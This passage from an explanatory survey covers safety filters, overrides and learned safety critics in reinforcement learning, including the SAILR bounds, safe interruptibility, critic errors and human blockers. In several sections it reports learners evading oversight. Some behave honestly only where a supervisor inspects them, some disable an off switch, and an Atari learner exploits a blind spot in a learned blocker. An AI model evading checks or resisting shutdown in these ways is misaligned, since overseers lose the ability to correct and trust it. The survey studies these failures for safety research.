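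Wagener and colleagues require at least one permitted action in every state. Under this condition, no optimal policy in the training environment triggers an override. The advantage rule always meets the condition, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup's choice, but a plain risk threshold may not, since every action in a state might exceed it.

### What the bounds promise

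Real training rarely finds an optimal policy, so the main theorem covers policies that fall short. Let V(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π in the real environment, and F(π) its discounted chance of failure. If π̂ is the learned policy and π* any policy the designer wants to compare it with, then, without the filter,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · P(π*)/(1 − γ) + ε,

F(π̂) ≤ Q̄(μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

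The other terms are:

- P(π*), the discounted chance that π* would trigger an override;
- ε, the gap between the return of π̂ and the best possible return in the training environment;
- Q̄(μ), the estimated chance of failure if the backup acts from the start;
- σ, an allowance for risk estimates that are too low.

The learned policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the filter would rarely interrupt, and it is nearly as safe as the backup.

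The safety bound follows from dividing failures into two groups. In the first, the learned policy never proposes an action that the filter would have blocked. The filter would not have changed these runs, so such failures are no more likely than failures with the filter on. In the second, the policy proposes at least one action that the filter would have blocked. Training penalizes each such proposal by 1, so a policy within ε of the best return can't make them often.

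The performance bound reflects the actions the learner never gets to try. If the designer of the fork robot accepts a 5% chance of a fall, the best policy earns 8.5 by sometimes taking the ledge. With η = 0.05, SAILR blocks every proposal to take the ledge, so the learned policy earns 8. This loss disappears if the comparison policy never risks failure, the filter uses exact risk estimates for the safest possible backup, and η = 0. Wagener and colleagues prove that, among the safest filters of this kind, this one leaves the learner the most room to explore.

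Both bounds are loose because of the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, the value in the experiments. In two of those experiments η was 0.08 and 0.2, which adds 8 and 20 to a bound on a probability that can't exceed 1. If a network's risk estimates are off by 0.001, σ can rise by about 0.002, which adds 0.2 to the bound. The highest possible return is 100, so a policy that falls short of the best by 1% of that has an ε of 1, which makes the safety bound useless. The theorem explains why the method should work, but its bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about the policies that Wagener and colleagues trained.

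### SAILR in simulation

The first test used a point robot that earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5. The robot had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so it couldn't follow the whole circle. The backup policy braked to a stop. One version of SAILR estimated the backup's risk with neural networks trained on 10 million examples. Two others simulated the backup, one with the robot's correct mass and the other with half that mass.

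Over 10 random seeds, all three versions of SAILR outperformed constrained policy optimization, a Lagrangian method, and a Lagrangian method with a learned safety critic as a filter. They had higher returns and were safer after deployment, and they had fewer violations during training. The result held despite the wrong mass, though braking is easy to predict.

The second test used a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. It was rewarded for forward speed and had to keep one part of its body between 0.4 and 1 unit above the ground. Over eight seeds, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, and its return after deployment was similar to that of constrained policy optimization. Wagener and colleagues report the results only as plots, so exact failure rates are not available.

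The half-cheetah test also included a filter that predicted the height only one step ahead. It allowed no violations in training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe when deployed without it. By the time this filter intervened, the runner may have had no permitted action left, as in the corridor example. The penalty was also only 0.1, which a fast runner could easily outweigh with reward earned earlier. Policies trained with a filter that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe after deployment, even when the filter's model had the wrong mass.

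A perfect safety record in training is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe without the filter. The better filter also required a lot of computation, with each training run taking 24 hours on a 64-core server, which is a practical reason to remove it after training.

### Algorithms that ignore the override

SAILR changes the learner's experience so that it avoids overrides. Other research pursues the opposite goal, a learner that isn't influenced by overrides at all. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) wanted to ensure that an agent doesn't learn to prevent or seek interruptions by a human operator. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarises their criterion as requiring that, after enough training, the expected value of the learned policy should be the same whether or not interruptions took place.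 If the interruptions then stop, the policy is optimal for the environment without them.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa, a related algorithm, needs only a small change. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis with the modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the task policy is π. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding whether to step in.

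The explanation lies in the update rules. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa adjust the rating of the executed action a by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · N − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate and N is the estimated value of the next state s′. They differ only in N. Evolution strategies have no such rule. They try variations of the whole policy and keep those that earn more reward.

| Algorithm | Next-state value N | Response to overrides |
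|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | rating of the best action in s′ | ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | rating of the action the policy proposes in s′ | ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | rating of the action the machine executes in s′ | accounts for later overrides, but not the present one |
| Evolution strategies | none | accounts for all of them |

Suppose a junction leads either to the fork or to a tunnel worth 7, and rewards are not discounted. When the robot proposes the ledge, the filter almost always substitutes the path, but it has allowed the ledge often enough for the robot to correctly estimate the ledge's value at 9.

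- Q-learning values the fork at 9, the rating of its best action. The robot goes to the fork, proposes the ledge and gets 6.
- Virtual Sarsa also values the fork at 9, because the ledge is what the policy would propose there.
- Empirical Sarsa values the fork at 6, because the machine actually takes the path. The robot chooses the tunnel. If it ever reached the fork, it would still propose the ledge.
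- An evolution strategy finds that going to the fork and proposing the bridge earns 8, the most available.

Without the filter, the first two policies take the ledge and fall on one trip in ten. They are optimal for the reward because taking the ledge earns an average reward of 9. They also meet the criterion for safe interruptibility, which protects the operator's ability to intervene, but a policy that meets it is safe without the filter only if the reward already accounts for the danger.

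The convergence proofs also require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A filter that always blocks the ledge action breaks this requirement, so that action's estimated value stays where it was when the filter was added.

These results assume that the program stores the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning does account for the override if the program stores the proposed action instead, but only if the override depends solely on the state and the proposed action. The program stored the proposed action in most of the set-ups that Hamilton and colleagues tested, so their agents could adapt to the override, and some came to rely on it.

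### When adapting means evading

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner can get around overrides. It can move to states where they are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can change its policy so the supervisor doesn't step in.

One of their experiments allows both. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing it honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in each case. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation, and aborts the task if the policy would exploit the flaw there. Aborting lowers the agent's reward by 3. The environment reverses the agent's choice 10% of the time to ensure exploration.

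In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping them. The rewards and the 10% reversals imply that they averaged −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody checks, and averaged 0.6. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned 2.7, compared with 1.8 for behaving honestly in both. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the most desirable here despite scoring lowest, because they leave the flaw in the reward visible to the supervisor.

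An algorithm that ignores overrides can also ignore harmful changes to its actions. In a small grid world, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later movements random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored this change too, and the other two avoided it. No algorithm behaved well in both grids unless the designer chose separately how to record each kind of change. *Discovering Agents* (2022) also notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal for the agent.

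### Keep the filter or train without needing it?

The case for a permanent filter is strongest when a single failure is unacceptable. The theorem that a perfect filter does not reduce final performance assumes the filter stays in place, and none of the evidence for removing it comes close to a guarantee. SAILR's safety bound is too loose to guarantee safety in its own experiments. The best docking agents still broke a speed limit about once per attempt when they flew without the filter. *Learning When to Act* treats the override as a hard safety floor for the deployed controller, and the training reward could not replace it.

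A policy that depends on its filter has no protection when the filter fails. Suppose a filter misses one ledge proposal in 100, and a robot that crosses the ledge falls one time in 10. A robot that proposes the ledge on every trip then falls about once in 1,000 trips. If training reduces ledge proposals to one trip in 100, and the filter still misses one in 100 of them, the robot falls about once in 100,000 trips.

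These arguments support training the task policy as if the filter will be removed, then keeping the filter whenever possible. SAILR or a large enough override penalty can train such a policy, though it will lose some performance if the filter is too strict. Designers who expect a human to interrupt the machine for reasons outside its reward have to be more careful, because a learner that avoids overrides may find ways to evade the human.

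If the filter must be removed, engineers should first run the policy without it in a simulator and count safety violations separately from task success. Some runs should start in states close to danger, where the filter used to take over and the task policy has the least training experience.

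## What happens when the safety critic is wrong?

A safety critic can make two kinds of error. In a false pass, a dangerous action scores below the risk threshold and the machine executes it. In a false alarm, a safe action scores above the threshold and the safety policy takes over unnecessarily. At the fork from the first section, a critic that scores the ledge at 0 lets the robot take the ledge, where it falls on one trip in ten. A critic that scores the bridge at 0.3 sends the robot down the path, which carries a penalty of 2 per trip.

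Raising the threshold for an override reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Dangerous proposals are usually rare, so even a good critic's overrides can be mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and the critic catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 proposals, it stops 95 dangerous actions, lets 5 through and blocks 999 safe ones, so more than nine in ten overrides are false alarms.

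### Where the errors come from

The critic is sometimes wrong because it has had too few failures to learn from. After ten lucky trips along the ledge, for example, it still scores the ledge at 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps unsafe records in a separate store, so the designer can decide how many to use in each round of training. This gives the critic enough failures, but its scores can then overstate the real risk. If half the training examples are failures and only 1% of real steps lead to one, the average score rises from 0.01 to 0.5. Unless the designer corrects for this, a threshold of 0.05 no longer corresponds to a 5% risk.

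A neural network also scores states unlike any in its training data, and the score alone doesn't show when it is wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that learned filters can confidently rate such states as safe when they are not.

Sometimes the critic lacks an input it needs. Suppose a vehicle moving at 4 metres per second needs 8 metres to stop on a dry road and 16 on a wet one. If it is 12 metres from a wall, it can stop in time only on a dry road. If the critic sees only distance and speed, and a tenth of its training data comes from wet roads, its best estimate of the collision risk in this state is 0.1. An override threshold of 0.05 would then cause false alarms on dry roads, while a threshold of 0.2 would cause false passes on wet ones. More data of the same kind won't help, because the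 critic still can't tell the two roads apart. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) addresses this kind of hidden change.

The last cause is the filter itself, because a working filter makes failures rare in the new data. If the program discards old records, the critic ends up training on almost no failures, its scores drift down, and dangerous actions start to pass again. False alarms last because blocking an action prevents the experience that would correct the critic, whereas a false pass eventually produces a failure it can learn from. If the filter wrongly blocks the bridge and the safety policy always takes the path, the program will never collect data showing that the bridge is safe.

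### A policy that searches for gaps

Suppose 20 of the actions available in a state are dangerous, and the critic has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

This critic would catch 95% of dangerous actions in a test that chose them at random. But the task policy doesn't choose at random. If the missed action earns more reward than the safe ones, training makes the policy propose it more and more often, until it may do so every time it reaches that state. The number of failures then depends much more on whether the critic has a gap than on how small the gap is. Reducing the chance of any gap from 64% to 5% would require cutting the critic's miss rate from 5% to 0.26%.

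In practice, errors are correlated because a network gives similar actions similar scores. If the errors on all 20 unsafe actions occurred together, the chance of any passing would be only 5%, but all 20 would then pass. The search has a milder effect on false alarms, because when the filter wrongly blocks a safe action, the policy can often find another safe one that the filter allows.

### When no safe action remains

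If the critic wrongly passes even one unsafe action, the machine can leave the safe set, and every action may then score above the threshold. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) handles this case as SQRL does. The program draws up to 100 actions from the task policy and, if none passes, executes the one with the lowest score.

Drawing many actions and checking each with the critic is a reasonable last resort, but it also raises the chance of finding one that the critic wrongly passes. If every available action is dangerous and the critic has an independent 5% chance of passing each one, there is a 99.4% chance that it will pass at least one of 100. The machine then carries on as if that action were safe.

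Even when failure is certain, the choice of action can matter. The vehicle from earlier sections, 8 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second, will hit the wall whatever it does, but full braking reduces the impact speed from 5 metres per second to 3. A critic that estimates undiscounted failure probability scores both braking and not braking at 1, so its scores give no reason to brake. A reachability critic still scores braking as better because it measures how far the vehicle overshoots.

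When the critic flags every action as unsafe, it may be wrong about all of them. The machine may then stop or retreat for no reason, and the designer can't tell from the scores alone whether the danger is real.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues train their critic to err on the side of caution. They add a term to the usual squared error:

α · (average score of actions in the data − average score of actions the policy would choose).

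Training minimises the total, so it pushes scores up for actions the task policy now favours and down for actions that are common in the data. The number α sets the strength. If the network could adjust each score separately, one round of training would give

score = target + α · (π/d − 1),

where π is how often the policy chooses the action and d is how often it appears in the data.

Suppose the ledge makes up 10% of the stored trips but the policy now chooses it half the time. With α = 0.05, the ledge's score rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The path makes up 60% of the stored trips and 20% of the policy's choices, so its score falls slightly below its true value of 0. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but it can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

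The threshold adapts to recent experience:

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − failure rate in the previous round),

where χ is the permitted chance of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, and the program usually has to fall back on the action with the lowest score.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each policy update is at most

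χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)².

The terms other than χ and γ are:

- ζ, the sampling error in the measured failure rate;
- Δ, the critic's average overestimate of how much the policy's actions add to the risk;
- δ, the limit on how far one update may change the policy;
- ε_C, the most that the new policy's actions change the expected risk in any state.

The overestimate has to offset the last term, which is 14 when γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε_C are 0.01. Ignoring sampling error, Δ must then exceed 0.13 before the bound falls below 1, where it can limit a probability. Nobody can measure Δ without knowing the true risk.

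The experiments are more informative than the bound. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it and teaching a four-legged robot to walk. The method cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. The most similar of those methods also had a safety critic but measured uncertainty with several networks. Each result comes from only four random seeds.

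Failures continued even with χ set to 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures to the critic's errors early in training, which their theory can't fully account for. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

### Caution only where the critic is unsure

Adding caution everywhere creates false alarms in places that the critic already understands. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, also object that it can flatten the critic's scores, which leaves the task policy without a useful gradient. Their Uncertain Safety Critic gives each record its own weight for the cautious term:

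weight = log(1 + u) · k.

Here u measures how strongly the record would change the critic's parameters. A large u suggests that the critic has seen few similar records. The factor k is 2 if the predicted cost is above average and 1 otherwise. A familiar, low-cost record with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1, while an unfamiliar, high-cost record with u = 10 gets 4.8.

After each update, the program also picks the records where the critic's predictions are most uncertain and estimates the danger in each from similar records where the predictions are more certain. This can fill gaps in the data, but it could also hide a narrow hazard between two safe places.

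The table gives the average reward and cost per episode. Cost should stay within the limit.

| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertain critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
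| CarButton2 (5) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The uncertain critic had a lower cost than the conservative one in five of the six tasks and a higher reward in four, but its average cost exceeded the limit in four tasks. The headline reduction of about 40% in violations matches the CarButton1 comparison with a learner that had no safety critic. The uncertain critic's cost in that task was slightly higher than the ordinary critic's.

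Bethell and colleagues write that conservative critics lower costs further than ordinary ones do, but their figures show this in only two of the six tasks. In a separate test on CarGoal2, they compared each critic's map of danger with the true one. The conservative critic separated safe from unsafe places best, but its gradients were the least accurate. This matters because the task policy learns from those gradients through a Lagrangian objective. An override depends only on which side of the threshold an action falls, and the experiments don't test the critic in that role.

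*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for uncertainty by training four cost critics and relying on the more pessimistic estimates, so one low estimate is less likely to let a dangerous action through. The paper calls this technique a heuristic. If each critic independently missed 5% of dangerous actions, all four would miss the same one only about 6 times in a million, but critics trained on the same data tend to share its gaps. If each also independently blocked 5% of safe actions, about 19% of safe actions would be blocked by at least one critic.

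*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* presents a filter that adjusts its switching rule based on observed errors in its predictions. The filter can therefore adapt after deployment, but this helps little if the first large error destroys the machine.

### A bound from a learned model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the critic's score with a prediction that includes a margin of error. They learn how the machine moves using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an average outcome and a variance. The variance grows where data are scarce.

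The shield works like model predictive shielding, but it predicts a region of likely states at each step instead of a single state. Every region must stay within the safety limits, and the last one must lie inside the invariant set. Suppose the model predicts that a vehicle will stop 2 metres short of a wall. The shield allows for about 3.8 standard deviations of error. If one standard deviation is 0.4 metres, the margin is 1.5 metres, so the action passes. If it is 0.6 metres, the margin is 2.3 metres, so the backup takes over.

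If the risk at step t is at most εₜ, then

probability of a safe run ≥ 1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T).

With a risk of 0.0001 per step, the bound is 0.98 for 200 steps and 0.90 for 1,000. (The results table lists these values, although its caption gives a risk of 0.00001.) For an unlimited run, the designer has to reduce the permitted risk over time so that the sum of the risks across all steps stays small.

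The bound rests on several assumptions:

- Engineers supply a linear backup policy and a correct invariant set, and the machine starts inside that set.
- The machine's behaviour doesn't jump abruptly when its state or action changes slightly.
- The model's error estimates are reliable, which the theory guarantees only with some probability 1 − δ.
- The predicted states follow a distribution close to a bell curve.

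Goodall and Belardinelli checked the last assumption by comparing their formula with 5,000 samples from the learned model. In the obstacle tasks, the samples failed a standard test for symmetry at most of the later steps. Goodall and Belardinelli consider these small deviations negligible, but a bound of 1 in 10,000 depends on rare outcomes far from the average. Samples from the learned model also can't show whether that model matches the machine.

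The proof also wrongly assumes that each predicted region holds at least 99.99% of the probability. The region's size comes from the formula for a single variable, and with four variables a region of that size holds about 99.4%. This weakens the general claim but doesn't affect a check against one flat limit.

The tests covered ten simulated tasks with five seeds each. By the end of training, the shielded learner had a perfect safety record in all ten. In seven, it also had the highest reward, or tied for it, among the methods with perfect safety, even though the two rival shields had the advantage of exact models and no random disturbances. Violations did occur early in training, which the bound doesn't cover because the model's error estimates were not yet reliable.

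In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield overrode the task policy at every step because the verified invariant set was so small that the shield could rarely confirm a way back to it. The robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright but never learned to hop. A shield can therefore have a perfect safety record while blocking everything the task policy tries to do.

### Looking for failures before deployment

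Designers can also search for the gaps themselves before the task policy exploits them. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a loop for correcting a policy that has already failed:

1. A search program looks for counterexamples, which are starting states from which the policy reaches a failure.
2. Training corrects the critic until it gives all the known counterexamples a negative score, meaning unsafe.
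3. Training then changes the policy to earn as much reward as possible while the critic scores those starting states as safe.
4. The program tests the policy from those states again. If any still lead to failure, it repeats steps 2 and 3. Otherwise, it searches for new counterexamples.

Suppose a vehicle starts 10 metres from a wall at 4 metres per second. It needs 8 metres to stop, but its policy brakes too late and the vehicle hits the wall. The search finds this starting state, the critic learns to score it as unsafe under the current policy, and the policy learns to brake earlier.

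Simulating every small change to the policy would take too long, so the critic guides the repair. A separate program then checks the repaired policy by searching for counterexamples to its safety, so a wrong score from the critic wastes time but doesn't by itself make the result unsafe. The strength of this check depends on the program. A falsifier reports only genuine counterexamples but may miss some. A verifier also reports only genuine ones, but it always finds one if any exist, so the policy is safe if a verifier finds none. This guarantee covers every permitted starting state over a fixed number of steps, but only for environments without randomness.

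The repair loop may never end. After the policy changes, training the critic on the new failures may erase what it had learned about the old ones. The next update can then return the policy to its original, unsafe form. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data. They report no experiments, so their work doesn't show how often the loop finishes or how much the repair reduces reward.

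### Proofs and track records

These methods support quite different claims about safety.

| Basis for the claim | What it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a correct model (Alshiekh and colleagues) | every run, with any task policy | the model allows everything that can really happen |
| Learned Gaussian process model | a minimum chance of a safe run, with any task policy | a valid backup, reliable error estimates, nearly bell-shaped predictions |
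| Conservative critic (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | the chance of failure after each policy update | enough overestimation, small updates, enough data |
| Repair with a verifier (Boetius and Leue) | every starting state, for one finished policy | the loop ends, and the model is correct and not random |
| Uncertain critic (Bethell and colleagues) | average results in six tasks, with no guarantee | real use resembles the tests |

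Testing can sometimes support as strong a safety claim as a probabilistic bound. About 150 independent runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that at least 98% of runs are safe. That equals the Gaussian process bound for 200 steps without assuming anything about bell curves, though the test conditions have to match real use. Testing soon becomes impractical for stricter targets. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion flight hours, the aviation standard from the first section, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

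A test record also applies only to the policy that produced it. If the task policy keeps learning, it may find a gap in the critic that the tests missed, so earlier successes are weak evidence of future safety. The guarantees for the shield and the Gaussian process method hold for any task policy, so they remain valid during further training as long as their assumptions hold. When the model is wrong, the shield's hard guarantee can fail without warning, as it did with the worn valve in the water tank. A Gaussian process gives some warning of unfamiliar states, because its margin of error widens there, but not of changes that don't appear in its inputs.

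## Does the arrangement work with human supervisors, robots that see, and language models?

Nobody knows how to write a formal rule or safety margin for spilling a bag of sweets, but anyone watching can tell when it has happened. A human supervisor, a network trained on labelled images or a language model can recognise the failure instead. The filter must also predict the spill before it happens, which is harder.

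### A person who blocks, then a network that imitates

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person supervised a learner playing Atari games. At each step, the person saw the screen and the learner's proposed action. If the action looked catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one, and the learner received a penalty instead of the reward.

The program stored every proposal with a label for whether the person had blocked it. After 4.5 hours, it used these labels to train the Blocker, a neural network that imitates the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training and stayed in place permanently. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold low to try to catch every catastrophe.

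Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so they chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | never happened |
| Space Invaders | shooting the player's own defensive barriers | never happened |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame |

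Learners without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not visibly slow learning. The blocked learners improved faster and scored much higher than learners that were penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing it.

The penalised learners never stopped causing catastrophes, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything they could earn. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong learner still proposed the forbidden move after mastering the game, and found that it did so in about one episode in 80. The proposals stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. The network was forgetting the danger as it stopped encountering it, because later updates overwrote what it had learned. The probability of a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in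 ten.

The supervisor could avert all three forbidden outcomes at the last moment, and therefore needed no skill at the games. In Pong, the Blocker always substituted the same action, moving up. Preventing the loss of a point would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. The experiments did not test dangers that require foresight.

### A learner that fooled the Blocker

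In Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. If the bird dies at the right moment, the player repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The reward therefore encourages the deaths that the Blocker has to prevent.

The first Blocker worked well for about 16 million frames. The learner then found a gap of the kind described in the previous section. It could wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate.

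Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000. In Pong, by contrast, the Blocker stopped every learner they tried from entering the forbidden zone, including one previously rewarded for entering it. A paddle near the bottom of the screen always looks much the same, so learners had little to exploit.

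### How the hours grow

The supervisor's working time is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic proposals the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each such proposal. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

ρ was low early in training because the learner often proposed the forbidden move. Once it had mostly stopped, ρ rose to about 100,000. If supervision had started at that point, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. A safer learner therefore takes longer to supervise in this way.

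Harder games also take longer to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would need at least a year to watch those frames, and conclude that their method would not scale to such games. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break.

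One suggestion is to call the person only when the learner approaches danger or an unfamiliar place. But the program that decides when to call must then detect every new kind of danger, which was supposed to be the person's job. Another suggestion is to have the learner seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them.

### Learning from a takeover

On physical robots, a supervisor often takes the controls for several seconds instead of blocking one action. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes how several methods use these takeovers. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over, and the robot learns to imitate the corrections. RLIF records a negative reward when the takeover begins and otherwise relies on reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL stores the corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience.

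The choice matters when the person corrects badly. Suppose an arm reaches for a cup too fast, and the operator jerks it back. A robot that imitates the operator learns to jerk, while one trained with RLIF learns to avoid whatever led to the takeover, so the correction itself doesn't have to be good. But the RLIF robot may also learn to evade the supervisor, as in Langlois and Everitt's experiment.

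All these methods still need a person to watch, decide when to step in, and steer. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learned agent, which also decides when to hand control back. This agent trains alongside the task policy, and a person takes over only as a last resort. The arrangement resembles Recovery RL with a person as backup, and it reduces the person's work only as far as the second agent can be trusted.

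### A filter that works on images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. The cameras can't see the sweets inside the bag, and nobody has a good equation for how the bag bends. The filter learns what it needs in three stages:

1. A world model learns from recorded images and actions. One network compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z. Another predicts the next latent state from z and an action.
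2. People label the images in which a failure is visible. A classifier learns from them to give acceptable latent states a positive score and failures a negative one.
3. A safety critic and a safety policy train on sequences that the world model predicts. They use the reachability equation from the third section, with z as the state and the classifier's score as the margin.

The third stage causes no further spills, because it takes place entirely inside the world model. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action and hands control to the safety policy if that state's value is too low.

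Nakamura and colleagues first tested an image-based safety critic on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem with an exact solution. The critic wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 starting states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle, the safety policy succeeded in 240, compared with 246 for a version that knew the car's exact position. When the training data contained no right turns, the critic rated states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

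In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one sequence, the critic identified the red blocks' fall as unavoidable at step 14, whereas the classifier detected it only at step 28, when they had already fallen.

This test also compared two kinds of critic within the same world model. The table shows the results of 50 runs for each filter.

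| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure-probability critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure-probability critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability critic | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The failure-probability critic, trained as in SQRL, was very sensitive to its threshold. The lower threshold prevented three more accidents in 50 runs but stopped most of the useful work. The reachability critic did best, but it still let the arm topple a block in one in five runs.

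### Skittles and M&M's

Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 sequences for the real arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, a person lifted the bag safely in 150, and a person spilled the sweets in the other 150.

To get a task policy that would spill reliably, they trained one on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. With an ordinary open bag, this policy spilled in 73.4% of runs, and the filter reduced that to 26.4%. With 15 runs each, these rates correspond to 11 and 4 spills. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of such experiments, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

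The filter also made the spills smaller. Without it, the arm often spilled about 85% of the bag. With it, three of the four spills were a single Skittle, and the largest was 24% of the bag. A second task policy, trained on careful demonstrations, hardly ever spilled, and the filter did not hinder it. The filter also worked when a person controlled the arm. It stopped a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed a sideways swing, and did not interfere with a grasp at the open end.

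Replacing the red bag with a green or purple one made no difference, nor did putting a black cloth on the table. But the filter failed to prevent spills from stiffer bags of plain and peanut M&M's. With the plain ones, it intervened before the spill but still couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network classed the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the world model had not been trained on how the new bags move. They offer no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the critic can combine.

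A world model can also invent a happy ending. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car entering a forbidden region that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. Their filter therefore treats uncertainty as a failure in its own right. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u enters the margin:

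margin = min{ classifier's score, κ · (ε − u) }.

With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a disagreement of 0.8 gives a margin of at most −0.3, however safe the predicted image looks. The safety policy then steers back towards familiar situations. Seo and colleagues choose ε using recordings kept out of training, so that familiar movements pass with a chosen probability, but the method doesn't guarantee a probability of catching unfamiliar ones. One of their tests is the game of Jenga, where the training data lacks most of the ways a tower can fall.

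### Accept, correct or replace

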